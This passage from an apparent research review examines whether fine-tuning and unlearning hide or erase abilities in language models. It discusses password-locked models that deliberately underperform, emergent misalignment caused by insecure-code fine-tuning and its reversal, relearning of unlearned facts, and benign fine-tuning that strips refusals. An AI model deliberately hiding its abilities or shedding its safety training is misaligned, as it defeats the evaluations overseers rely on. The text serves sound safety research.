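On MMLU, the models needed a few hundred examples. The number of bits per example may explain much of the difference. The correct letter out of four supplies at most 2 bits, so 300 letters supply at most 600 bits. A single written solution of 200 tokens also supplies 600 bits if each token is moderately surprising to the model, at 3 bits each. Greenblatt and colleagues likewise suggest that whole solutions are more informative than letters and harder to memorize.

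Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, and training on either code or mathematics helped with both. This transfer mostly worked even when each area had its own password, although on MMLU it varied by subject. Even training locked models on answers by the weak model they had learned to imitate slightly improved their performance on two of the four tasks, although those answers were no better than the ones the locked models were already supposed to give.

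However, fine-tuning on a subject that had not been part of the locking was not very effective at restoring the hidden ability, even though the model certainly still had it.

Greenblatt and colleagues taught small networks to apply sequences of simple functions, then compared ways of locking that skill. Networks locked throughout training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards by fine-tuning, and using more data for locking also made unlocking harder. Because the hidden skill was the same in each case, these results fit the view that the data needed for restoration depends on how strongly a skill is suppressed, and count against the view that it reflects how much content is missing.

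Earlier work had suggested that fine-tuning mostly hides skills. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) describes models that had seemingly lost the ability to write stories with a plot twist. They relearned it from fewer examples than a control model needed, and ended up better at it.

Password-locked models illustrate a switch, but they aren't evidence that unlearning creates one. A password gives the model a simple rule for when to perform badly, and Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that abilities hidden for other reasons may depend on context in more complicated ways.

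### Restoring aligned behavior

Harmless data can also restore good behavior. Emergent misalignment turns out to be easy to reverse. In an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, after which it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They then trained it on correct examples for 35 steps of four examples each. (That makes 140 examples, though the paper mentions 120 in one place and 200 in another.)

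Fine-tuning on secure code reduced the misaligned answers to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5%.

A shared switch would explain why so little training was enough, and there is some direct evidence for one. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many separate features. One feature, which responds to toxic speech by unpleasant characters, was more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar control over four open models, where changing a single feature could bring a misaligned model's rate of bad answers nearly back to normal.

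Producing the misalignment also seems to take little information. Wang and colleagues caused it by reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer. They take this as a sign that broad misbehavior is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. Vetter and colleagues found that the form of the data mattered more than its content. Human-written texts about villains and domination did not reliably cause misalignment, but questions and answers based on the same texts did.

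The bad behavior probably depends on several features, however, rather than a single switch. Wang and colleagues found ten features with a strong influence, most of them connected with sarcasm, fiction or toxic speech, and different features led to different kinds of bad behavior. Some kinds had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. The general bad behavior went away quickly, while correcting the insecure coding required examples of secure code, as one would expect from graded access.

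This may not be a case of release. Every piece of correct health advice shows an assistant being honest and helpful, which is the behavior that returned, so the data may have taught that behavior from scratch. Training a model that had never behaved well for the same 35 steps would show how much GPT-4o's recovery depended on its earlier training.

### Does one switch hide all the facts?

A shared switch is a good first approximation for RMU, since removing one direction per layer restored the biology score. NPO models usually regained less, which fits graded access better. But a plateau in recovery is weak evidence on its own, because a damaged model or a short training run can also produce one.

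Experiments that change how separately a model suppresses its facts are more convincing. Yoon and colleagues ran one by paraphrasing the forget set, after which training on other authors' names no longer revived the forgotten ones. In the formula, unlearning seems to be able to rely on s when the wording is uniform, but has to build up the uᵢ when the wording varies.

*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) describes a method that makes a model unlearn several groups of questions in layers. In one test with three groups of MMLU questions, retraining on group A restored group C at a rate of 0.77, where 1 means full recovery, while retraining on group C restored group A at a rate of 0.00. If a single switch controlled all the questions, retraining on either group should have restored the other equally well.

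More thorough suppression also seems to last longer. Some researchers unlearn with only a small part of the forget set, because this can lower the scores just as well as using all of it. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) found that unlearning done this way may be easier to undo with later fine-tuning than unlearning with the full set.

Graded access fits more of the evidence than the other accounts, but with a separate uᵢ for every fact, it can be made to fit almost any pattern of recovery after the results are known. It is testable only if researchers can measure the suppression beforehand and predict which facts will return. Chen and colleagues have made a start with a score that they compute before any relearning. It is high when unlearning changed weights that matter for the forget set and spared those that matter for the retain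 set. The score separates methods that edit a few selected weights from those that change nearly all of them, but it is much worse at ranking methods within the second group, which includes most of the common ones.

None of the three accounts explains why unrelated training should weaken a suppressor. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* considers two possible explanations for its small networks. Almost any disturbance may be enough, or learning unrelated clauses may pull the weights back because the clauses share parts of the network. The weights retraced the erasure, which favors the second explanation. Whether it also holds for language models is unknown.

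### How many bits does a skill take?

Steps and distances depend on the training method, so a measure in bits would make it easier to compare experiments. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose one. The superficial alignment hypothesis is the idea that a model learns nearly everything in pretraining and that later training mostly brings it to the surface. To make this precise, they define the complexity of a task T at performance δ, given a model with weights θ, as

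$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta) = \min_P\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

This is the length in bits of the shortest program P that reaches the required score using the model. The program may contain a prompt, trained LoRA weights, or fine-tuning examples. Text that the model already predicts well takes few bits, because the program can store it compressed and use the model to decompress it.

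Before adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-weight OLMo 3 to 72.2%. That is about the size of a short paragraph of uncompressed text, far too little to encode arithmetic and English from scratch. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues started from random weights instead, the smaller OLMo 3 reached at most 1.1%, compared with 67.6% when they started from the pretrained weights.

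The last few points required much more information. The smaller OLMo 3 needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K, and another model, SmolLM3, kept improving until the program was around 6 gigabytes long. After the developers' own post-training, programs longer than 10,000 bits made little difference. This may be partly because post-training had included data for these tasks. So a model may already have a skill and still need a lot of data to perform at its best.

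All these figures are upper limits, since someone may find a shorter program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using the measure to assess the risk of releasing a model's weights, but they did not apply it to removed behaviors. One could do so by setting θ to the weights after unlearning and δ to the score before unlearning.

A short program is good evidence that a model already has a general skill, because a list of answers doesn't help with new problems. For facts, it is evidence only if the program is shorter than the missing facts, or if the test uses facts that the program can't contain. For example, the complete answer key to the WMDP biology test takes at most 2,546 bits, or 2 per question, so a program of 4,358 bits could contain the whole key.

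*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) takes a different approach to distinguishing elicitation from teaching. Its measure is roughly the total number of bits the model needs to encode each training answer just before training on it, minus the number the finished model would need for the same answers. This difference estimates how much usable structure training has moved from the data into the weights. It is close to zero for random answers, because they contain nothing to generalize.

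The study also shows that a single example can settle many bits of uncertainty. Suppose unlearning had scrambled every answer with the same code, chosen from 1,024 possibilities. One example that reveals the code supplies 10 bits and makes thousands of answers readable, because the weights still contain the answers. Neither the number of examples nor the number of bits needed to specify each answer separately would explain this recovery.

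### Why lost refusals reveal less

Lost refusals and returned facts are also very different evidence because they take different amounts of information to specify. One bit could specify the change from refusing all 440 requests in SORRY-Bench to answering all of them, since the model only needs to learn to answer. Specifying the 157 held-out dates in one of Deeb and Roger's tests takes 314 bits.

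Nearly any instruction dataset supplies the one bit of information needed to remove refusals, so reteaching predicts that removing them will take little training. The other two accounts predict the same, so finding that little training is enough can't distinguish among the three here. In Guo and colleagues' models, 25 steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca ended most refusals. Those steps may have released an older tendency to comply, or they may have taught the models something very easy to learn.

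Models that have learned to say "I don't know" fall between models that lose refusals and models that regain facts. The change needed may be as simple as removing a refusal. But the retrained model then gives a particular author's name, and getting it to answer would not produce that name unless the weights contained it.
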